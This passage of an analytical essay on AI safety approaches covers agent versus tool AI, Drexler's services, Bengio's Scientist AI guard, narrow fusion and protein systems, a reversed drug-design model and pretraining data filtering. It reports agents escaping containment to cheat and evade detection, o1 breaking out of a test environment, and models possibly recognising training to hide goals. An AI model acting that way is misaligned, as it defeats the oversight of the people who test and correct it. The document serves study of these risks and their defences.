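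The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to leave things alone, and it does not address safety. Gwern also uses "agency" very broadly. Much of the evidence concerns choices within a computation, such as attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Language models have attention, but attention alone does not let them do anything except produce text. A tool can therefore have much of what Gwern calls agency without acting on the outside world. Most of a modern system's knowledge arguably still comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and its skill as an agent builds on that knowledge.

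However, letting a model choose its own experience does seem to help. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a model from Induction Labs that trained on experience it found for itself. In November, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of command-line tasks that were not part of its training. GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's best model, and comparing two models doesn't isolate the effect of letting one of them choose what to explore. Still, the result is what we would expect if Gwern's argument is right.

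### What agents add on long tasks

The largest benefit of agency probably comes from being able to check work along the way. Suppose a job has k steps and a model gets each one right with probability s. If it has to give the whole job as a single answer, with no chance to test anything, it succeeds with probability

sᵏ.

If a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, a complete answer has about a 0.6% chance of being correct. The model would need about 170 complete answers, or 17,000 steps, on average to produce one that works. An agent that tests each step and repeats the ones that fail needs only about 105 steps on average (100/0.95). This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the test catches all of them. Real tests miss some mistakes, but the gap is large enough that the agent would keep an advantage even with quite imperfect tests.

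The best 2026 results on long tasks, such as Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and its 60-hour attack on HAWK, came from agents. Neither project was a controlled comparison, so we can't tell exactly how much agency added. But without an agent, work of this length would usually require a person to run the tests, read the errors and ask again, thousands of times.

An agent doesn't need much freedom to benefit from testing and correcting its work. To write proofs, it needs a place to keep files and a checker to run. An AI designing a reactor could do a lot with a physics simulator on a sealed computer, leaving people to order the parts and build the prototype. Denying an AI system access to the outside world therefore reduces its ability much less than denying it any way to test and correct its work.

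Confining an AI makes it safer only if the confinement holds. Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such behaviour comes with effectiveness, because training an AI to solve harder problems makes it more persistent, and persistence looks a lot like having goals. Its examples include OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of a test environment to repair a faulty test.

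So the evidence favours Gwern on usefulness. It also suggests that developers who want the benefits of agency should be careful about where they put it, and two detailed proposals describe how to do so.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a large collection of services in place of a single general agent. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text. Some services develop new services, so the collection could eventually perform almost any task at a level beyond human ability, without any single system having plans for the world. Agents would be one kind of product among many. AI research could still speed itself up through automated development tools, without a machine that rewrites itself.

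Drexler uses engineering design as an example of planning that doesn't need an agent. For a reactor, one service might propose magnet layouts while others simulate the fuel and estimate the cost, and engineers would choose among the results. He argues that human oversight adds value to this work rather than just slowing it down.

Drexler also responds to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice. He says developers can score advice by the results it would bring if the client followed it, and give no credit for persuading the client to follow it. The system in the disease example would then have to recommend a treatment that works. He concedes that competition might still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

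The main objection is that services are easy to combine into an agent. A short program can give a goal to a planning service, pass each step of the plan to another service that carries it out, and send the results back to the planner. The whole arrangement is then an agent, even though no single service is. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues more broadly that if people learn to build well-behaved agents, with or without tools as components, it will probably be trivial to build badly behaved ones by the same methods.

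Drexler doesn't deny this. He argues that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent with one overall goal, but says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study. His list of risks includes services that help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to develop. His proposal is therefore only partly a capability limit, because all the abilities are still available and the safety comes from how people assemble the services. That can work well inside a careful company, but anyone else with access to the services can assemble them differently.

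For the fusion user, a collection of services has much the same weakness as GPT-N. Every service could do its job perfectly and the danger could still go unnoticed, because none of them may have the job of considering whether a design could be used to make a bomb. The obvious fix is to add a service that checks every design for danger before anyone sees it, whether or not the client asks.

### Scientist AI

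Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build roughly that service. In 2025 he and a group of co-authors set out a design called Scientist AI, and in June of that year he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, means of acting and direction towards goals, each of which comes in degrees. Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two.

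The core of the design is a Predictor that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. For harder questions, an Explainer proposes relevant theories, much as a scientist would, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is and averages over them. The ideal answer is the probability that follows from reasonable starting assumptions and all the data.

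One of the two features meant to keep goals out of Scientist AI is the way its designers prepare the data. An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, so it can pick up their habits of flattery, deception or self-defence along with their knowledge. Gwern thought the danger of agents inside tools was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, turned out to be good at playing an agent. In Scientist AI's data, measurements, proofs and program outputs appear as facts, and nearly everything else appears as a record that a particular person said it. The Predictor has to explain why the person said it, and one possible explanation is that it's true. Bengio compares this to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

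This would change how the system handles Donald Hobson's example of a careless inventor. A language model asked for an article about a fusion reactor writes it in the inventor's voice. The Predictor would treat the article as something written by a person who may not have noticed the danger.

Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the problem with such rewards using a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to forecast the result. The player can guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting defeat and then losing on purpose. To remove this incentive, the designers train the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data. It can forecast what would happen if people read its answers, but it never gets a better score for making the forecast come true.

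Any acting is left to separate code, the Scaffold, which people can inspect. Before the Scaffold releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event H would be if it released the answer, and how likely H would be if it didn't. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the two using log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). The rise in risk is

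Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold),

where "logit" means the log-odds. If Δ reaches a chosen threshold α, the user gets the reply "noprediction". In LawZero's example, somebody asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor thinks it has a 55% chance of working, but also sees a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the answer.

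The same mechanism can check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and depending on the risk, the patch is installed, held for human approval or replaced with a safer alternative. This would keep the productivity of agents while placing them under the supervision of the goal-free system.

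### The safety argument and its weak points

Bengio and colleagues support the design with a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of H beyond an agreed limit even with the safeguard in place. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far each falls short of the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, when the network is random. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. At every stage of training,

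probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. The proof adds up the bands and takes a few lines. The main dispute is whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either in practice.

The case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users in 100 critical exchanges each, it would have to judge 10,000 dangerous replies safe. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They offer this number only as an illustration. Errors made by one network are rarely independent, since a single misconception can cause thousands of them.

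The argument for a small C is that training doesn't reward causing harm, so it doesn't directly favour the dangerous Predictors. One objection is that a capable system might develop goals anyway, such as making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training data is fixed, so the Predictor can't improve its score by changing the world. The incidents with o1 and other agents are at most weak evidence against this reply, because developers had trained those systems to achieve results. But the reply rules out only a direct incentive. An accidental link between accuracy and danger could still make C large, and only experiments can show whether one exists.

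Another objection is that the Predictor might contain information that it doesn't report, which is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, the Predictor assigns each reason a probability, and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. They acknowledge that this is a partial solution, because a network could still encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

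The designers also have to define the harm, H. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition good enough to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs doesn't have to be that good, because training never pushes the Predictor to get around it. That argument is fair for the Predictor alone, but weaker when the Predictor screens an agent's plans, since the agent may try many plans until one gets through. The theorem doesn't cover hostile questions, deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built around the Predictor.

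LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case in July, says that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the Predictor, since the honesty that makes it accurate is also supposed to make it safe. But the whole system does trade usefulness for safety, because each "noprediction" withholds an answer that someone wanted, and a lower threshold produces more of them.

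### What LawZero has built

LawZero has funding but hasn't yet shown a working Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropists and had received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027.

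The safety case describes what the data-sorting step must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for it. This is a large gap, because the argument against imitation depends on that step. Bengio and colleagues list testing this step among their next tasks. They also propose searching trained networks for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

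LawZero's published measurements concern other organisations' language models. In one experiment, its researchers disturbed the internal signals of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence, then asked the models to identify that sentence. All of them could do so easily, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that models might use such signals to recognise when they are in training. If so, a system with hidden goals could behave well only during training. This is a reason to want systems without hidden goals, but it is not evidence that LawZero can build one.

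LawZero's first product will probably be the guard rather than a replacement for today's assistants. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's staff describe a tool that other companies could attach to their existing models. They say they would celebrate if those models became so safe that nobody bought it.

### A fusion request to a system without goals

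Removing a system's goals would not have prevented the accident in Wentworth's story, because GPT-N had none. More important here, Scientist AI assesses harm without being prompted, while GPT-N does not.

Suppose the Scaffold has working plans for a generator that could be converted into a bomb, and H is the event that home-made bombs kill more than a thousand people in the next 20 years. The Predictor estimates the chance of H at 0.1% if the plans stay private and 30% if the Scaffold releases them, an increase of about 6.1 in log-odds. For a generator that nobody could convert, the chance might rise from 0.1% to 0.11%, an increase of about 0.1 in log-odds. Any threshold between 0.1 and 6.1 would stop the dangerous plans and let the harmless ones through.

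H could also be much broader. If it were defined as more than a thousand people dying because of the release, the designers wouldn't have to think of bombs. This is an advantage over the formal proof, which needed a list of possible modifications. Unlike a value-neutral impact penalty, H counts only what people have decided to call harm.

When a risk is tiny, a small increase in its probability can cause a large change in log-odds. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3, so a threshold of 1 would block an answer that is almost certainly harmless. Bengio and colleagues treat all probabilities below some floor as equal to the floor. This removes the problem if the floor is high enough, but a high floor also hides small chances of enormous disasters.

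The Predictor would also have to recognise the danger, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the available data would be enough for it to do so. An honest Predictor that was unsure about a new kind of machine should give a cautious estimate, so it would tend to withhold the most original designs, which are the ones people would most want.

The theorem offers little reassurance here because it concerns harms that need a long series of coordinated errors, whereas letting the fusion plans through takes only one. If 1% of Predictors would make that mistake, the estimate, which was one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the chatbot, becomes one in 100. A user could also ask about the magnets, the fuel and the casing separately, and each answer might pass. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable result, and they suggest a running total of risk, which would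 have to cover the same user's questions across many conversations.

A bare "noprediction" is also less helpful than the conversation that Abram Demski proposed. The user wouldn't learn why the plans were dangerous and might take the same request to another AI system. The Scaffold could add the Explainer's reasons, but telling people that a cheap generator converts easily into a bomb is itself risky, so the safeguard would have to assess that message too.

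If every garage generator can easily be converted into a bomb, a well-made Scientist AI would withhold all of them, leaving the user safe but without cheap power. If only some can, the Scaffold could reject those and keep looking until it found one that was safe to release, even if the user never thought to ask about bombs.

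## Narrow AI for fusion, proteins and drugs

Scientist AI would need extensive knowledge of weapons and people to judge whether a reactor design was safe to release. Other researchers would rather build systems that are very good in one field and weak everywhere else. AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, is already such a system, and people don't generally worry that it will deceive its operators or help someone commit a crime. A similar system for fusion might let engineers produce cheap power without building anything like GPT-N.

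### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for this approach in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He compares narrow AI to ordinary software. A strong chess program makes moves nobody could predict, but it only plays chess. People can't fully predict even which kinds of task a general model will be able to do. For example, GPT-4 learned to produce accurate text and also picked up many abilities its developers hadn't expected.

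Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from combining autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, AlphaGo is highly intelligent but narrow, and a small language model is general but not very intelligent. He would allow all of these, take more care with systems that have two of the properties, and prohibit systems that have all three at a high level until people can show that they are safe.

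Aguirre's proposal would use liability law to discourage companies from building systems that are autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Developers of such a system would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove carelessness, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges. Developers of a narrow, weak or passive system could apply to be covered by the ordinary rules, which require proof of fault.

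GPT-N could probably have qualified for the ordinary rules. It was general and extremely capable, but it only answered questions, and Aguirre lists capable, general and passive systems among those that deserve lighter treatment. His scheme mainly targets systems that escape human control, which GPT-N never did. He makes an exception for some subjects, saying that an expert virology system should probably get stricter scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. A regulator could treat fusion the same way, but only after somebody realized that a fusion design might be dangerous.

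In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre accepts that his limits would slow some things down. Cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". But he expects people to lose "surprisingly little" overall, because scientists with good tools can do most of what an AI scientist would do. He gives an example close to the fusion case, writing that "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist – we have those!" He adds that people can build AGI later if it turns out to offer something that tools can't, but may not be able to undo a disaster.

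Narrow AI might not be enough to deliver fusion power. Nuclear physicists have worked on fusion for decades without building a commercial power plant. Better tools may be all they need, but if they need an idea that no physicist has had, a tool that relies on physicists for ideas might not provide it.

### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, similarly proposes systems that far exceed human ability but concentrate on particular problems and have limited autonomy. He expects a set of specialized systems to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than one system that can do everything. Medicine is his main example, and he also predicts that AI will help to "finally crack fusion power".

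Suleyman was franker than most executives about the drawback of such limits. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports him as saying that developers will have to give up some capability to keep people in control, which he called "a very tough tradeoff". One limit he had in mind was that people should be able to control AI models in language they understand, although the models work with long columns of numbers. Neither he nor Aguirre estimates how much capability their limits would remove.

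Many of Microsoft's customers might lose little if its AI were less capable. Albergotti argues that businesses would be happy with average intelligence if it came with superhuman reliability. He also quotes an opposing manifesto in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that a death AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". That argument is strongest in medicine, where Suleyman most wants to advance AI, but it is a much weaker objection to his approach if narrow systems can produce the cures.

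Suleyman's medical example applies a general model to a narrow job, so it is not really a narrow system. He reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, books or search engines, so the gap would be smaller in a hospital. Nori and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that MAI-DxO has a general language model play several doctors with different roles. The best result used OpenAI's o3, which could also write software and discuss nuclear physics.

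Microsoft has continued to develop general models. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes how the company's superintelligence team, now under Ali Farhadi, builds its own frontier models and tunes them for specific industries. By October 2026, when Microsoft published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, it offered separate models for speech, images and code, along with a reasoning model for complex problems. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company has also drafted a 37-page code of conduct meant to keep people in control of its models from 2027.

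Tuning a general model for hospitals makes it better at medicine without removing its other abilities. A rule that the model should discuss only medicine is like Yudkowsky's rule against driving blue cars, in that the ability remains and the rule works only while someone enforces it. AlphaFold needs no such rule because it was built only to predict molecular structures. A developer who wants the safety of a narrow system therefore has to build one that never had the other abilities.

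### Narrow systems in fusion research

Fusion researchers have built several narrow AI systems, many of them for tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that use magnets to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma shifts constantly and must not touch the walls. Engineers traditionally designed separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and redesigned much of this system when they wanted a new shape.

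In 2022 Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, replaced these with a single neural network. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* describes how the network learned by trial and error in a simulator, earning a reward for keeping the plasma close to a target shape. It then controlled a real tokamak without further training, reading 92 measurements and setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the machine.

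The researchers still had to decide which shapes were worth trying and write a reward for each. They also knew that their simulator was unreliable under some conditions, so they designed the training to keep the network away from those conditions. Otherwise, the network might have learned behavior that worked only in the simulator.

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo et al., 2024) describes a later system for preventing a fault in which the magnetic field lines break and rejoin, letting heat escape and sometimes ending the reaction. The researchers trained a neural network on records of past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to forecast this fault. A controller then adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high while limiting the predicted risk.

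Other systems help engineers before they switch a machine on. Google DeepMind's TORAX simulates how heat, particles and electric current move through a plasma, and uses a neural network in place of a slow calculation of turbulence. It can also calculate how a small change in each setting would alter the result, which an optimizer can use to adjust the settings. In October 2025 DeepMind announced that it was working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to apply TORAX and reinforcement learning to SPARC, a tokamak that the company is building in Massachusetts.

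HEAT-ML, which the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory presented in 2025, is narrower still. It predicts which parts of SPARC's inner wall are in the magnetic "shadow" of other parts and so escape the worst heat. The original program could take about 30 minutes to calculate this, while HEAT-ML takes milliseconds. The first version covered 15 tiles near the bottom of the machine.

Stellarators, which hold the plasma with twisted magnets, suit this kind of work especially well. They don't need a large current in the plasma, so they are easier to run steadily, but their complicated shapes are very hard to design by hand. In *ConStellaration*, Cadena, Merlo and colleagues (2025), from Proxima Fusion and its partners, released a large collection of simulated plasma shapes for other researchers to train models on. They also set three design problems of increasing difficulty. The hardest is to find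 a range of stable designs that trade compactness against simpler magnets.

### What the tools leave to engineers

In each of these cases, people had already defined the question precisely. They had a simulator or a set of past experiments, and a numerical measure of how well the system was doing. A narrow system can then search far more possibilities than an engineer could, or do in milliseconds what used to take half an hour.

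A power plant also raises questions that nobody has put in this form. Its builders have to choose between a tokamak, a stellarator and something else. They need walls that survive years of radiation, a way to produce fuel and a way to replace worn parts by remote control. These requirements conflict. For example, a smaller machine may be cheaper, but it has less room for shielding and concentrates heat on a smaller area of wall. A model can calculate how much shielding is lost for each metre saved, but the builders have to decide whether the smaller size is worth that loss.

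Engineers could build a narrow tool for each of these problems too, but they would still have to find out how the parts affect one another. A plant with 20 main systems has 190 pairs that could interfere, and the trouble may appear only when three or four systems interact. A model of the cooling pipes won't show that a pipe blocks the robot arm that replaces the wall tiles unless somebody has included the arm in the model.

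So narrow tools probably couldn't design Wentworth's garage generator by themselves. They might help people design it, since a search with a good simulator can find machines that no engineer would have thought of. But people would make the main choices and combine the results, and they would have more chances to notice a danger than a user who received the finished plans.

They would also lose the ability to ask the system about the danger. GPT-N could have confirmed it if asked, but a network that controls magnetic coils or a model of wall tiles can't. Narrowness protects against a different danger, that of a bomb-maker asking the same system for a weapon.

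Real fusion machines are much less alarming than the one in Wentworth's story. A tokamak contains very little fuel at any moment, and the reaction stops when something disturbs the plasma, so the machine can't explode like a bomb. AI for plasma control is fairly safe because of this physics, not because the AI is narrow. A general model controlling the same plasma would not make it any more explosive.

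### General models on the same ground

General models can now do much of the work that once seemed to need a specialist. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions.

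This result undermines the idea that only a physics specialist can do expert physics. But the problems were well defined, so someone had already turned a vague question into a calculation. A reactor project would also need many such calculations. At the same success rate, a design that relied on 100 calculations would contain two wrong answers on average, and engineers would have to find them.

General models have made progress in biology but still seem to benefit from the help of specialized models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how its general models reasoned and wrote code to design new proteins intended to bind to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs do. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates.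 OpenAI put the overall success rate at 11%, according to UA.News (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026).

Specialized systems already had higher reported success rates. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo (2024) had success rates from 9% to 88% across seven targets. BindCraft, another protein-design system, averaged about 46% in results reported in 2025. The targets and tests differed, so these rates can't fairly rank the systems, but they don't suggest that general models have overtaken specialized ones.

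The difference matters less than it might appear, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has an 11% chance of working, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n designs works is

1 − 0.89ⁿ,

which reaches about 90% with 20 designs. At a success rate of 46%, four designs are enough. A drug company would prefer to test four, but it can easily afford to test 20. With reactors, where each test might mean building a machine, a fourfold difference in success rates would matter enormously.

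Narrow systems probably still design better proteins than general models do, and they are the obvious choice for controlling a plasma 10,000 times a second, which is far too fast for a large language model. General models are better at jobs that combine several kinds of work, such as reading papers, choosing an approach, writing a program and interpreting the result.

Narrow models and general agents also work well together, as OpenAI's experiment shows. A general agent can run a protein model or a plasma simulator much as a scientist does, and it can write the code to train a new one. This helps productivity but undermines narrowness as a safety measure, because the combined system has the narrow model's skill and the general agent's breadth. Aguirre hopes that engineers can build such combinations in ways that keep people in control, but this safety depends on how people assemble the parts,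 as it does with Drexler's services.

### The case that specialists win

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that specialist AI systems are almost always better than general ones. If so, companies would build them without any pressure from regulators. The paper, co-authored by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. A method does well on one kind of problem because it makes assumptions that suit that kind.

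Goldfeder and colleagues also argue for specialization on practical grounds. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry. A model with a fixed size and training budget has to divide them among its tasks, and training on one task can make it worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. Many large models deal with this by sending each query to a specialized part of the network.

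The theorem proves less than it seems to, because nobody needs a system that solves every possible problem, and the problems people care about have a lot in common. Fusion, aircraft design and weather forecasting all require fluid physics, mathematics and programming. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. Protein folding and laundry are an easy case for their argument because the two tasks share almost nothing.

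The comparison also assumes equal resources. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for an essay prize on AI risk, offers a bet that 1,000 different narrow networks will beat one general system given the same data and computing power. That may be true, but a company can sell one general model to millions of customers in every industry, so it can afford to spend far more on that model than a fusion company could spend on a model specialized for plasma. The general model can then be better even if it delivers less performance per dollar.

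The same essay argues that narrow systems can't take over because their developers freeze them after training. A frozen network forms no new memories, so it supposedly can't follow a plan with several stages because it won't know which ones it has finished. Agents have got around this by writing notes to themselves, which let them keep track of their progress through a long plan. Freezing a network limits what it can learn, but its ability to plan depends more on the software around it.

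Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about performance, their proposal wouldn't provide the safety that Aguirre wants, which requires a specialized system to stay specialized. They would measure an AI system by how quickly it learns new skills, and their goal is a system that can learn to beat people at any task people can do. A system built to adapt quickly is unusually bad at staying specialized. It might specialize in plasma physics one day and in weapons the next.

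### A drug-design model in reverse

Even a system that stays in its field can be dangerous if the field is dangerous. Urbina and colleagues showed this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They worked with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that used AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company how somebody might misuse its technology. The researchers write that they had never seriously considered the question.

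The company's model proposed new molecules and scored them. It normally rewarded a molecule for its predicted effect on a disease and penalized it for predicted toxicity. For the demonstration, the researchers reversed the penalty so that the model favoured toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 that passed their threshold, though the researchers made none of them. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic.

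The model was narrow. It had no goals of its own, couldn't act in the world and covered only one area of chemistry. It was still dangerous, because a model has to be able to recognize poisons to avoid them. A similar argument says that a system able to keep a reactor stable must be able to predict what would make it unstable. In the chemistry case, researchers tested the argument and found that only a tiny change was needed to switch the model from avoiding poisons to designing them.

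A list of candidate molecules is a long way from a weapon. The scores are predictions, and such models can be badly wrong about molecules unlike those in their training data. The list also doesn't show that a molecule would be stable or that anyone could make it. Anyone who tried would need a laboratory, skilled chemists and ingredients that governments control, and would be in great danger from the work. Wentworth's readers raised the same objection about bomb materials, and it is stronger here because the demonstration didn't make the materials any easier to get.

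Expertise is the obstacle that has changed most since 2022. Urbina and colleagues were professional drug designers working with their own model. General models can now run specialized scientific software and explain the results, as GPT-6.2's protein work shows, so a person may need less training to use a tool like theirs. A general model might also help with some of the later steps, which a drug-design model does not cover. Aguirre notes that a malicious person with enough money could already try to hire a team of chemists, but would have trouble finding people willing to do something so plainly wrong. A skilled and obedient AI system would remove that difficulty.

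Defences have improved as well. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders for dangerous sequences missed many hazardous proteins after AI tools had redesigned them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on updates, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to still work. Like the drug study, this one was done entirely on computers.

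Such checks work because a person with a dangerous design still has to buy something from a supplier who can refuse. Some developers of biology models now also act earlier, by leaving data on dangerous viruses out of training. This is harder to do with a drug-design model. If its developers removed the information about toxicity, people could no longer use it to design poisons deliberately, but it might accidentally propose poisons to people looking for medicines.

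## Removing dangerous knowledge or restricting access to it

A drug-design model has to be able to recognize poisons, but hardly any of the thousands of uses of a general language model require knowledge of weapons. Its developers may therefore be able to remove that knowledge and lose little else. They can keep the relevant documents out of the training data, or they can try to erase the knowledge from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning. They can also leave the knowledge in and control its use by training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking those requests with filters, and giving full access only to vetted users.

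The earlier developers remove or restrict dangerous knowledge, the more people they keep from getting it. A model that never learned about a weapon can't describe it to someone who steals or downloads the model, but it also can't help a vaccine researcher who needs the same facts. A filter at the point of use can make an exception for the researcher, but anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

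### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of data filtering. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, leaving documents on dual-use biology out of the training data for some of them, to find out whether filtering would keep that knowledge out of the models and whether it would make them worse at anything else.

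A modern training set has hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little computing power on each one. The researchers first had a language model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A classifier, a small model trained to sort texts into categories, then determined which of the remaining documents to remove. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

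For most of the training, the researchers used only the word list, which removed 8.4% of documents. They compared the two methods in the final phase, which gives extra weight to specialist material. There, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the list and the classifier together removed 5%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless, which gives a rough idea of how much ordinary science a word list alone removes.

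The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the model rated each choice separately, without seeing the others.

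On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, although an unlearning method lowered those scores slightly more. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology.

The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and fine-tune them, which means training them further on documents of one's choice. Fine-tuning usually undid earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of it, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related biology text.

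O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not a large amount in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good training material. The harmless stand-in they used and its test questions cost its makers more than $200,000.

The filter did not stop the models from using dangerous information in a prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A model with a search tool could therefore look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could do the same search without the model. That is more reassuring if one page contains the answer than if a skilled reader would need weeks to assemble it from hundreds of papers.

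The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own computers. The company could put the sensitive material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A trusted virologist would lose much less than with a model that permanently lacked that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. They tested only factual knowledge, in models much weaker than those now on sale, but other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made the resulting models easier to trick.

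### Filters at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Arc Institute

AI companies filter their training data too, but they have published few details. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the data for an open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, none of the companies that reported filtering had described their methods, how much they removed, or precisely what effect it had. Stella Biderman, a researcher on that project, told Fortune that companies keep quiet because of competition and worries about copyright.

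Anthropic published an experiment of its own the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the share of its knowledge that survived was

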